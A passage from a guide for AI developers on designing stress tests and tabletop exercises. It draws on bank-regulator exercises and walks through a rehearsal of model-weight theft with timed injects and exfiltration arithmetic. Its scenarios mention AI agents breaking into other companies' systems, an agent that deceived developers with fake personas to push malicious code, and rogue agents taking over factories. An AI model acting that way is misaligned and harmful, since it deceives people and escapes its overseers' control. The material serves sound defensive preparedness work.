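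The Bank of England's (2024) system-wide exploratory scenario involved far more calculation. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms took part. The Bank gave them a story covering ten business days, in which geopolitical tensions cause a sudden market shock and a hedge fund defaults, and daily values for about 40 market prices and indicators. In the first round, each firm modelled the effect on its own business and reported what it would do.

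The Bank then added up the answers and compared what the firms expected of one another. In the second round, it gave them a worse scenario that reflected their combined reactions and asked whether they would now act differently. The people in the firms thus influenced what happened next, as players do in a tabletop exercise, although they responded mostly with numbers.

Investment funds, insurers and other firms outside banking faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for extra security when prices move against an investor. Many expected to raise cash through additional repo, a form of short-term borrowing against bonds, but the banks said they would generally not provide more of it at the start of the shock. Each borrower's plan looked sound until the Bank compared it with the lenders' plans. Several groups of firms also intended to sell sterling corporate bonds at the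 same time, faster than anyone would buy them.

The ECB found a similar problem in its 2026 reverse stress test. Many banks planned the same kinds of rescue measures, which may work less well if they all take them at once.

The Bank of England considers the results more useful for understanding how firms behave and affect one another than for predicting the exact effects of a real shock, and it does not regard them as a forecast. The firms reported what they would do without having to make real trades, such as selling bonds at a loss.

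The Bank's sector simulation exercises, known as SIMEX, are closer to a large tabletop exercise. Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019) describes the November 2018 exercise, in which 29 firms and market infrastructures responded to a severe simulated cyberattack and a long outage at one of the world's most important banks. The next exercise lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022). The Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a scenario in which an infrastructure failure would force the whole financial sector to shut down and restart.

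These exercises test coordination, including the framework firms and authorities use to agree on a joint response. They don't produce a measure like a capital ratio, but the organisers can check whether firms acted on earlier lessons. After the 2018 exercise, the organisers reported that the sector had carried out the previous exercise's recommendations, according to Markets Media's *Bank of England sector resilience exercise* (2019).

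The Bank of England linked the two approaches in 2026. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a test based on the failure of a cloud provider, with a scenario aligned to that year's SIMEX. In the previous test, firms modelled the impact of a disruption and then discussed their response in workshops. The Bank plans to publish the 2026 findings in summer 2027.

In May 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, combined these methods even more closely in a month-long stress test run in real time. The five scenarios included a cyberattack, a financial downturn, an earthquake and a hurricane. Insurance Times reports that the firms did not know them in advance. According to Cueto's *London insurers face live PRA stress test*, the supervisor was examining both the effect on the insurers' balance sheets and how they made decisions.

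Finance also runs pure live drills. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses rehearsed the default of the same fictional member at the same time. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and cover the loss if either side fails. A&O Shearman's *Global CCP fire drill exercise summary report* (2026) describes the drill as the largest of its kind so far.

### What AI developers could borrow

The capital ratio itself would not work for AI developers. Banks have long records of loan defaults, but developers have almost no record of losses from stolen model weights or from a pathogen designed with a model's help. They also have no agreed measure equivalent to capital, and no regulator has set a minimum.

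*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) divides a process that uses AI into steps, assigns a range of possible outcomes to each and runs many random simulations to estimate the overall risk. Where no data on AI exist, it partly fills the gap with data from a comparable phenomenon. Its example is a warehouse in which robots take over picking from people, where the approach is reasonable because warehouses keep records of human pickers. For the theft of model weights, the result would depend almost entirely on the comparison chosen. An analyst who used figures from ordinary data breaches would estimate a very different loss from one who used figures from the spread of weapons technology, and there would be no good way to choose between the two estimates.

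Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring their capacity to respond instead of the eventual harm. The alert backlog could be calculated without estimating what a misuser might do, using only figures from the company's own records or a drill. Developers could also measure how long staff take to revoke an access key, how many customers they can notify in a day and how many hours it would take to copy the weights over a given connection. The Bank of England's cyber tests already use a measure other than capital, an "impact tolerance", which is the most disruption to a service such as payments that the Bank is prepared to accept. A developer could similarly decide that no serious alert should wait longer than 24 hours.

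The weakness of this approach is that the developer would choose its own pass mark. A bank cannot lower its minimum ratio after seeing the result, but a developer could easily raise its limit from 24 hours to 48. It should at least write the limit down before the test, and preferably show it to someone outside the company.

The ECB's division of labour would also suit AI developers. A government body could send all of them the same questions about a theft or a dangerous model, then ask a few to show that they can do what they described. Companies that might be chosen would have a reason to answer carefully.

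A shared scenario in two rounds may be the most valuable thing to copy, because no developer can run one alone. Suppose that attackers exploit a flaw at a cloud provider used by three developers. In the first round, each developer says it would ask the provider's security team for immediate help and call the same small group of government experts. The organiser adds up the requests and finds that the provider can help only one company at a time. In the second round, the developers must decide what to do without that help. If each company had run its own exercise, the facilitator would probably have assumed that the provider was available, and the shortage would not have come up.

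Such an exercise needs an organiser that rival companies trust with their plans. The Bank of England has legal powers over many of the firms in its exercises. Most governments have no comparable authority over AI developers, but such authority may not be essential. The Bank's second system-wide exercise, on private markets, includes 17 asset managers that it does not regulate and that joined voluntarily, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

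The timetable would have to be much shorter. The Bank launched its first system-wide exercise in June 2023 and published the final report in November 2024, using the firms' positions from October 2023. In the meantime, hedge funds had gone from net lenders to large net borrowers in one of the markets under study. A developer may replace its main model several times in 17 months, so a smaller exercise that delivers results within weeks would be more useful than a thorough one that describes safeguards the developer no longer uses.

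The choice of method depends on what the developer wants to find out:

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How far would the backlog grow if alerts rose fivefold? | Quantitative stress test |
| How large a surge can the team absorb? | Reverse stress test |
| How many alerts do reviewers really get through in a day? | Live drill |
| Who may suspend a large customer? | Tabletop exercise |
| Which factors would matter in an emergency that nobody has seen before? | Tabletop exercise or game, followed by a calculation if the relationships become clear |
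| Do several companies' plans rely on the same outside help? | Shared scenario in two rounds |
| How likely is the emergency? | None of these |

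## Setting the objectives, choosing the players and writing the scenario

The American manual described earlier, FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020), puts the scenario last, after the purpose, scope, objectives and evaluation standards, whereas people who design exercises tend to start with the story. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues ran 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly students. Their paper, *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), gives a practical reason to find out first what the players need. Designers who relied on intuition tended to build exercises about whatever interested them, and these worked technically but had little effect.

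Suppose a developer wants to prepare for one of its AI agents breaking into another company's computer during a safety test. The developer's playbook allows the on-call safety lead to stop all test runs of a model. The exercise designers want to find out whether she would do so if it meant delaying a release.

### Naming the decision and writing the objectives

Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, told Billy Hurley of IT Brew that he asks clients why they want an exercise. It helps if they can name a weakness, such as a poor plan for crisis communications. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley also interviewed, thinks most people hold exercises only because they heard it was a good idea. They end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons", he says, with no measurable outcome.

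An objective turns the reason for the exercise into something an evaluator can mark as met or not met. Trainees who follow Kentucky Emergency Management's *HSEEP Course Activities Guide* (2022) practise writing objectives that name a specific action and a standard for judging it. For the agent that broke into another company's computer, the designers might write:

- Before news of a second break-in arrives, someone with the authority to stop all test runs decides whether to stop them.
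- The players call the affected company before they have established the cause.
- The lawyer names every authority that must receive a report, and the deadline for each.

"Improve coordination between the safety and legal teams" would not work as an objective, because two evaluators could watch the same session and disagree about whether coordination had improved. The first objective tests whether anyone makes the decision, so it is met even if the safety lead lets the tests continue. Its deadline is an event in the scenario. A limit in real minutes would suit a live drill, but here players may talk through an hour of the emergency in five minutes.

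Foard writes separate objectives for technical staff and executives. The technical team might practise its documented procedures while someone notes where it improvises, and the executives might decide whether to pay a ransom. If the designers combine these objectives in one session, half the participants will probably be idle most of the time. Vykopal and colleagues recommend checking every planned activity against the objectives, preferably with a second designer who can challenge the first one's ideas.

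CISA's exercise with AI companies in June 2024 shows how an aim can be too vague. One purpose was to set priorities for information sharing. In *Thoughts*, his comments on the exercise, Joseph Lucas praises CISA for running it and wants more like it, but considers "information sharing" too broad a problem. He would ask which data each party lacks and what the holder risks by handing it over. He argues that the channels may already exist and that organisations may stay silent because sharing seems riskier than it is worth. The risk also depends on who is listening, because a company in such a group may be sitting beside its customers, suppliers and competitors.

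In the example, Lucas's questions narrow the aim to finding out whether the developer would give the affected company the agent's activity logs the same day, even though the logs reveal how the developer tests unreleased models. An aim is probably too vague if the players can meet it by agreeing to share more, without naming a document they would send.

The US Army set a narrower aim for an exercise with industry. According to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, it asked participants to identify existing AI tools that could help its cyber defenders, and an official ruled out developing requirements from scratch. Anyone could check afterwards whether the exercise had produced a list of such tools.

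A broad aim is easier to defend when no plan exists yet. A CISA official told CyberScoop that part of the purpose in 2024 was to agree on vocabulary with companies new to the field. CISA did not have a draft playbook to test until the second exercise, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. RAND's exercises on advanced AI are exploratory too. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn what the players were trying to work out, which capabilities they lacked and which playbooks they wished they had. Players cannot fail an exploratory exercise, so a developer that already has a playbook needs stricter objectives.

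### Choosing players who hold the authority

The simplest way to draw up the invitation list is to go through the objectives and write down who would have to agree to each action. For the agent's break-in, the list would be the on-call safety lead, the manager who could overrule her, the head of the delayed release, the lawyer and an engineer who knows how to stop the tests.

If the head of the release sends a colleague to play him, the colleague can only guess whether he would object. The deputy who would decide in his absence is a better substitute. The designers may want to start with the deputy and have the head of the release join halfway through, as if his flight had just landed, to see whether he reverses the deputy's decisions.

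RAND chose its players differently because it had a different purpose. Its team first invited officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then agencies with national-security duties that advanced AI might affect, people recommended by earlier invitees, and interested policymakers. It also invited analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The team wanted both technical and non-technical players because real decisions would probably involve both. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

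Designers who want to explore a problem should look for a variety of players, and an analyst can usefully play a cabinet secretary. To test a plan, designers should look for the people named in it, because an analyst playing a company's head of security cannot reveal that the real one thinks he needs the chief executive's permission to disconnect a server.

### Two hours with sixteen people or four hours with fifty

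RAND and CISA chose very different formats:

| | RAND's "Day After" exercises | CISA's exercise of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours | Four hours |
| Participants | 10 to 16 | More than 50 |
| Stages | Two turns | Three modules |
| Players | Individuals, in these runs as members of the US National Security Council | Staff of AI and security companies and government agencies |
| Scenario in brief | A national crisis 12 to 18 months ahead | Hackers get past an AI agent that defends an organisation's e-mail |
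| Speaking time per person, if one speaks at a time and nobody gives a briefing | 7.5 to 12 minutes | Less than 5 minutes |

Smith and colleagues kept their format short and required no preparation so that they could run it many times with different groups. Senior people are also more likely to give up two hours than a whole day. In a group of 12, the facilitator can ask each person what they would do and still have time to discuss disagreements.

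Little can develop in a two-hour exercise. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the second opens with the same news whatever the players recommended in the first. They can look back on their earlier choices but don't have to deal with the results. They also have no time to work through a long playbook. Some exercises are even shorter. Vykopal and colleagues cite six on ransomware that lasted 20 to 70 minutes, which the 90 participating decision-makers found valuable but too short.

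According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024), the organisers of CISA's exercise kept some of the government participants out of the first two modules and brought them in for the third. The companies then had to work with newcomers who did not know what had happened, as they would in a real incident, which was more convincing than having someone pretend not to know.

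With more than 50 people, however, most will listen for most of the session unless the organisers split them into groups. People can also avoid difficult questions more easily. CISA's format suits organisations that need to meet and learn what the others can do. A developer that wants to know who may stop a test would learn more from ten people in two or three hours. It could still use CISA's best idea by keeping the lawyer and the press officer out of the first turn and having the engineers brief them when they come in.

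RAND set its scenario 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving quickly and the team wanted to explore a near-term crisis. That setting is less suitable for testing a current playbook, because players can assume that the company will have fixed its problems by then. RAND partly prevented this by telling players to assume that existing vulnerabilities would be much the same. A developer can prevent it completely by setting the scenario next Tuesday, with the staff who are on call that day.

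### Where to find a scenario

Past incidents are the easiest source of scenarios because nobody can object that they could not happen. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an August entry in its incident monitor, describes an AI agent that a British government lab had developed. The agent reportedly tried to get malicious code into open-source software and used fake personas to deceive developers and defend the code. Exercise designers could write a scenario in which a student publicly reports such an agent before the developer's staff have noticed anything. They should check the facts elsewhere first, since the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated.

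Incident records may also help break a designer's habit of starting every scenario with a hacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which did not involve an attacker. The figure predates today's agents and excludes incidents that companies did not disclose, so it should not determine how many exercises are about theft. But a developer whose scenarios all begin with an intruder is probably neglecting incidents caused by its own mistakes.

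A threat model, an account of who might attack a system and how, helps with incidents that have not happened yet. John Higginson of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Hurley that his team builds scenarios from the tactics of attackers active in the client's region and sector. Donohue starts with how a company stores and uses its data. An AI developer could similarly start with where it keeps model weights and who can copy them.

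System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, examines the commands that people or machines give to keep a system safe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst identifies how each command could become unsafe, and finally works out the loss scenarios, which are the causes that could produce each unsafe command.

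There are four ways for a command to be unsafe. Mylius applies them to a team that can shut down an AI agent suspected of leaking a company's code. The team may fail to shut it down, shut it down when nothing has leaked, act too late or keep it shut down for too long. The designers of the example exercise can treat the command "stop all test runs" in the same way:

| How the command becomes unsafe | Possible inject |
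|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The affected company's warning went to the sales department, which has not forwarded it |
| Giving it causes harm | An engineer reports that stopping the tests will delete the machines that hold the evidence |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | The head of the release asks for two more hours to rule out a false alarm |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The tests have been off for a day, nobody has found the cause, and the release team asks to restart them |

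The request for two more hours suits a tabletop exercise because sensible people will disagree about it. The problem of deleted evidence is partly technical, and a live drill on a copied system would show whether the machines disappear.

A full analysis takes a lot of work. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They judged that finding the defects they uncovered earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A designer who needs only one scenario can ask the four questions about a single command in an afternoon. The main risk is that the map is incomplete. If the designers forget that a cloud provider can also stop the tests, they won't discover the omission by asking the four questions.

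### Writing backwards from the decision

The designers write the last inject first, because it has to force the decision they want to test. In the example, the safety lead must choose between stopping all test runs, which would delay the release by a week, and letting them continue although the agent may break in somewhere else. For the choice to be difficult, she must have some evidence against the agent, but not proof. The designers therefore place an earlier inject in which the affected company traces the intrusion to the developer's network, since an attacker with a stolen access key could have left the same trace. The opening inject can be dull, such as a polite e-mail from a stranger asking whether the developer is scanning his servers.

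This chain breaks if the safety lead stops the tests as soon as she reads the e-mail. Vykopal and colleagues found that the hardest change for designers, who naturally think about what happens next in the story, was learning to ask what happens if the players don't do what they expect. Here, the designers could prepare a branch in which the intrusions continue from a cloud account that the stop did not cover, so that the safety lead faces a new decision.

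At the start, RAND gives its players intelligence reports and public information, and an expert briefs them and answers questions, so they don't spend half the session asking for basic facts. A developer testing its escalation process should give players less, and give different players different information. If the engineer has the network logs and the lawyer has the e-mail, the evaluator can see whether they tell each other what they have.

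Designers should leave the cause of an incident unclear if they want to know whether people will act before they are sure. If they only want to test the steps that follow a confirmed break-in, an unclear cause wastes time. In either case, the facilitator needs to know the true cause, or the answers to players' questions will soon contradict one another. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, RAND did not reveal who had launched the cyberattack. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

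Injects can compress weeks into a few hours, but jumping ahead also removes the waiting, tiredness and shift changes of a real emergency. The designers of the example might let the first hour of the emergency run slowly, because the decision is due then, and then jump to the next morning. Hurley also reports suggestions for realistic obstacles, including broken tools and a chief information officer stuck in a lift. Each obstacle should make one of the objectives harder to meet, not just entertain the players.

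In the American system, controllers, the staff who manage the exercise, also act for organisations that are not taking part, according to the Rhode Island Emergency Management Agency's (2025) exercise template. This is cheap and keeps the exercise private, but a controller who plays the cloud provider will tend to answer at once and agree to help. A real employee of the provider might raise an obstacle, such as needing a written request from a named contact who left the developer last year.

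Outside organisations are most worth inviting when the plan depends on something only they know. The cloud provider is the obvious candidate, followed by the police, who may want an account left open as evidence when the developer wants to close it. A regulator knows the reporting rules best, but its presence may make the lawyers too cautious to admit a mistake. The facilitator can usually play individual customers. If an outside organisation cannot attend, the designers should at least interview it beforehand and give the facilitator its answers, including how long it takes to respond at night.

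### Language models as writers and players

IQT Labs, part of a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, created HAIWIRE, a card game about AI incidents. People can play it without a language model. The *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules* have a group draw an incident card and discuss a response for about two minutes, then do the same for two to four injects. The cases come from a public database of AI incidents. One card describes a ride-hailing company that charges more per mile in neighbourhoods with more residents from ethnic minorities.

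After each inject, the players roll a ten-sided die to find out whether their response worked. It fails on 1 to 7, partly succeeds on 8 or 9 and fully succeeds on 10, so good and bad responses both have a 70% chance of failure. The game quickly gets people talking about AI incidents, but its results don't measure the quality of a plan.

In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had a language model play HAIWIRE in place of a group of people. A game took less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small human group. Their software, Snow Globe, can also draft a scenario, suggest which roles it needs, write injects and decide what happens after each move. The last task worked better when they added "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt.

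Hogan and Brennen also tested whether simulated players would follow an assigned character. In a crisis between two fictional countries, armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games when both leaders were peace-loving, 4 of 20 when one was a hawk and 14 of 20 when both were hawks. They warn against trusting the exact frequencies, but the characters clearly made a difference.

Other results give less support for replacing human players with simulated ones. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated players with human experts in a war game about the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The simulated players' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them hold a discussion first, and in those discussions they hardly responded to one another. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds.

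Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, ran into a similar problem when the CIA and IQT tried out AI assistants for human players. They had used a survey to personalise the assistants, which nevertheless behaved surprisingly alike in a preliminary test. The small model they used often leaned towards diplomacy even when this contradicted its assigned character. For the April 2025 game, they switched to a larger model and six ready-made characters, which behaved differently from one another. Three-quarters of the people surveyed afterwards said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered.

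Research on simpler games helps explain why simulated players can seem realistic but still be poor substitutes for real ones. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which a model's randomly chosen answer was, on average, more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's. Real groups include people who give unusual answers. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the simulated player an "average persona". When asked to choose a number, the model reproduced the most popular human choices but gave the less popular ones much too rarely.

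Several of these experiments used old models, but newer ones may not solve the problem. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models resemble people in aggregate but become more deterministic as they become more capable. Some studies also find them more cooperative and altruistic than people. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three recent models played 21 simulated nuclear crises with more than 300 turns in total, far more than most human groups would have time for. But all the players were models, so the tournament is mainly evidence of how models behave in a crisis.

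In a company exercise, the most valuable player may be someone who behaves unusually, such as a lawyer who refuses to let anyone call the affected company. If a model played the lawyer and gave the average answer, the meeting would run smoothly and the problem would stay hidden. More fundamentally, a model playing the safety lead cannot reveal what the real safety lead believes she is allowed to do.

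A language model is more useful before the exercise. The designers can have it play a draft 20 times to find out whether an early decision ends the story or an inject makes no sense. It can also draft the journalist's e-mails. *AgentBnB* (2025), which presents an exercise supported by a language model, criticises traditional exercises for being rigid and needing a lot of manual facilitation. A model could help with both. Vykopal and colleagues mention another platform on which AI agents write injects in response to players' decisions, but its creators have so far only proposed how to evaluate it.

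A draft scenario may describe real weaknesses, so any model used to write it should run on computers the developer controls. Hogan and Brennen designed Snow Globe to allow this. The developer should also avoid using the model whose misbehaviour the exercise simulates.

### Scenarios that leave nothing to decide

A scenario can meet every formal requirement and still have only one right answer. If the agent has destroyed a hospital's records and is visibly moving on to the next hospital, everyone will stop the tests, and the designers will learn only that their colleagues would act to prevent obvious harm. Typical signs of this problem are that participants agree within a minute or two and the facilitator keeps hinting at the "correct" response. Before the session, two designers can each write the best case for a different option. If one of them can't produce an argument that a sensible colleague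 would accept, the scenario needs a bigger downside to acting or weaker evidence against the agent.

Some objectives test whether players know a right answer, such as the deadline for a report to a regulator. These are fine as long as the designers recognize them as knowledge checks and don't build the whole session around them.

Players who reject the scenario's technical premise may argue about that instead of the decision they are there to make. If they spend the first half-hour explaining why the agent could never have obtained the access key, the decision may never come up. Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents take over factories around the world, could stall this way if the players were engineers. RAND deliberately accepted an uncertain premise because the possible harm was so large and the team wanted to explore it. A developer testing its own playbook doesn't have that reason, so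 it should ask an engineer who won't be playing to check how the break-in would work on the company's actual systems. If a player still objects during the exercise, the facilitator can let them choose a more plausible way for the agent to get in, then continue with the break-in.

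## Rehearsing the theft of model weights

Theft here means copying a model's weights out of the developer's control without permission. The developer keeps its own copy and customers notice nothing, so the only early sign may be an unusual flow of data.

### Who might steal weights and what they would gain

The main public study of the threat is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill. These range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to withstand one category of attacker.

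The study lists 38 ways to get at weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. The experts largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk and on what weaker attackers could do, but they disagreed more about what the strongest states could do.

A developer can be well protected against criminals and still be vulnerable to theft by a state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required protection against non-state thieves once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, for example. Anthropic expected to need protection against states only at a higher threshold. A company between these two thresholds has good reason to rehearse its response to a successful theft. RAND's study didn't cover that response.

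The thief avoids the cost of training the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the weights, the thief needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than $5 per million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The developer would not see what the thief asked the model to do.

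Developers can lose the valuable techniques and know-how behind a model without losing its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five levels for weights and added five more for these insights. Someone can reveal an insight in a conversation, whereas stealing weights requires moving a very large file.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, calls for a different exercise from weight theft, although RAND includes it among its 38 routes. A distilled model is only an imitation, and the developer can cut off the answers by closing accounts. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese developers of distilling its models covertly and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

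### Precedents and published exercises

As of 1 December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of weights from its own systems. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with people outside the company.

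Several intrusions in 2026 reached sensitive material other than model weights. Researchers from the security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that another security company, Cathedral, entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours and read salaries and meeting transcripts. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach the weights and had exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral has a commercial interest in a frightening result because it sells security services.

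In late October the blogger thezvi observed in *AI #192* that friendly testers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, and did not expect this luck to last. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak reassurance, because many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the initial training of a new model to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The delay was at least six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

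No government or frontier developer appears to have published an exercise on weight theft, although Anthropic's old policy listed a security incident involving weights among the cases to prepare for. Nexus SecOps, an anonymous training site, offers a ready-made exercise for six to eight people called *AI Model Intellectual Property Theft*, in which a senior engineer steals a model worth $45 million. The main loss in the scenario is competitive advantage, and the participants include lawyers and personnel staff but nobody from government. A frontier developer would have to add the danger that the stolen model poses to people outside the company.

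### Preparing the exercise

The following exercise is for eight players and takes about three hours. The players are the on-call engineer, the head of security, the head of safety testing, a lawyer, a personnel manager, a press officer, an executive who can approve an expensive shutdown, and someone from the cloud provider. They have three objectives:

- Someone with the authority to cut the connection does so before the copy is complete.
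- The players preserve the evidence needed to work out what left the company.
- They name the first outside organisation they would call and the person who would call it.

Only the facilitator knows what happened. An intruder has stolen the login of a senior engineer, who is on holiday and had no part in the theft. At 1.30 a.m. the intruder starts copying a 2-terabyte file of weights at 1 gigabit a second. If nobody stops it, the copy will finish at 5.57 a.m.

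The facilitator also has a list of how long each action takes in the scenario. Reaching the head of security takes 15 minutes, bringing in the executive takes another 30, and the executive then needs an hour to hear from the testing team and decide. If the players ask for all of this, the facilitator moves the scenario's clock forward by 105 minutes, even if they talked for only ten. Without the list, the players could consult everyone they liked before any more of the weights were copied.

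### Four injects between 2 a.m. and 6.10 a.m.

By 2.00, the account that runs overnight safety tests has sent 225 gigabytes to an unfamiliar storage location for no known reason. The engineer can cut the connection immediately or investigate first. Before anyone speaks, the evaluator asks each player to write down who has the authority to cut it, because after a minute of discussion they will all give the same name, which would hide any disagreement.

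The engineer has reason to wait, because the transfer is probably harmless and cutting it off would end the overnight test run. But the company can repeat the run, and it cannot get the data back. Another 75 gigabytes would leave during ten more minutes of checking. The engineer might block only the unfamiliar location, which would spare other work, but an intruder could then try a different one. The evaluator records when the players decided, the names on the cards, and what the players still wanted to know at that point.

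**2.25: signs that someone used an insider's account.** Login records show that the senior engineer's account changed the test account's permissions at 1.10. The head of security can suspend his account, but the personnel manager and the lawyer will want to be consulted before anyone treats him as a suspect. A two-minute phone call could settle the matter if he is innocent, but it would warn him if he is guilty.

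OpenAI faced a similar choice after it found a hidden recording device in a conference room on 30 September 2026. According to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), the company restricted the suspected employee's access in stages and agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that prosecutors announced a charge on 13 October and that OpenAI said it had no indications that he had taken weights.

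OpenAI could move slowly because it already had the device. In the exercise, data is still leaving, so the players should stop the transfer at once. They can let investigators decide how to approach the engineer. The evaluator notes whether the players start saying "he" instead of "his account", because the records identify only the account.

At 3.05, the developer's monitoring shows that about 700 gigabytes of data have left, but the cloud provider's log shows only 40. If the provider is right, most of the data may still be in the developer's storage, and the alarm may be a mistake. The executive, who has been hoping for such news, asks whether the team can stand down.

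The provider's log is 90 minutes behind and covers only the first five minutes of the copying. The provider's representative knows this but has instructions not to mention it unless somebody asks what the log measures. Until then, the head of security has no obvious reason to prefer either record. Waiting for a reconciled figure makes sense if the connection is already down. If it is still open, the head of security should act on the higher figure, because cutting the connection by mistake would do much less harm than letting the theft finish.

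The facilitator needs a second version of this inject for players who have already cut the connection. If they cut it at 2.05, the developer's figure is about 260 gigabytes, and the players must decide whether the lower figure justifies reconnecting. In both versions, the evaluator records which log the players believed, why, and whether anyone asked the provider to keep its records.

At 6.10, a journalist calls about an anonymous seller who is offering the complete weights online and has posted a small sample. The journalist wants a comment within half an hour, but the engineers need 40 minutes to check the sample. The executive normally approves public statements, but the press officer has to say something before the check is finished.

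When someone claims to be selling the developer's weights, the press officer in the exercise has to decide what to say publicly. Many sellers of stolen data are lying, and confirming the claim would help this one advertise. A flat denial could be false and would discourage people from taking precautions. A short statement that the company is investigating unusual activity would be accurate even before engineers compare the seller's sample with the developer's file. A match would show that the seller has some of the weights, but not necessarily all of them. The evaluator compares each sentence the press officer proposes with what the engineers knew at that moment.

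This inject works best if the thief is a criminal. A state would be unlikely to advertise the theft, so a company could rerun the exercise without the journalist to see how long the players keep investigating when there is no outside pressure.

### How long the players have

The time it takes to copy the weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A byte is eight bits, so a 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

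Suppose it takes 30 minutes to detect that the weights are being copied, 45 to escalate the alert and 60 to get permission to cut the connection. The copying then runs for 135 minutes before the connection is cut. If the on-call engineer may cut it on her own authority and needs five minutes to do so, the copying runs for 35 minutes.

| Connection speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share copied after 135 minutes | Share copied after 35 minutes |
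|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All | All |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 51% | 13% |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 5% | 1% |

At 1 gigabit a second, giving the engineer this authority keeps another 750 gigabytes inside the company. At 10 gigabits a second it makes no difference, because the copy is complete three minutes before the alert. Better escalation would not help at that speed, so the company would have to detect the copying sooner, slow it down or stop it automatically. A rule that cut off any unapproved transfer after 200 gigabytes would take effect in less than three minutes, after a tenth of the file had been copied. It would also interrupt any research team that forgot to get approval for a larger transfer.

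A speed limit on outside connections would give people more time. If the developer takes 135 minutes to respond, it can stop the copy before it is complete only if the connection is slower than about 2 gigabits a second. If it takes 35 minutes, the connection can run at up to about 7.6 gigabits a second. RAND observes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent, but whether this holds depends on how fast the developer's connections are and how quickly its staff react.

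The table is optimistic in several ways. A compressed copy of the model might be a quarter of the size and would take only 67 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit a second, so a response at 135 minutes would be too late at that speed as well. A slow transfer is also easier to overlook. If the monitoring took two days to detect a transfer at 100 megabits a second, the thief would have the whole file before the alert. Cutting one connection may also not block every route out, since weights are sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware too, as the speaker notes in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

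Stopping the copy halfway is only a partial success. Half the file won't run as the full model, but it may reveal something about the architecture, and the thief may come back for the rest.

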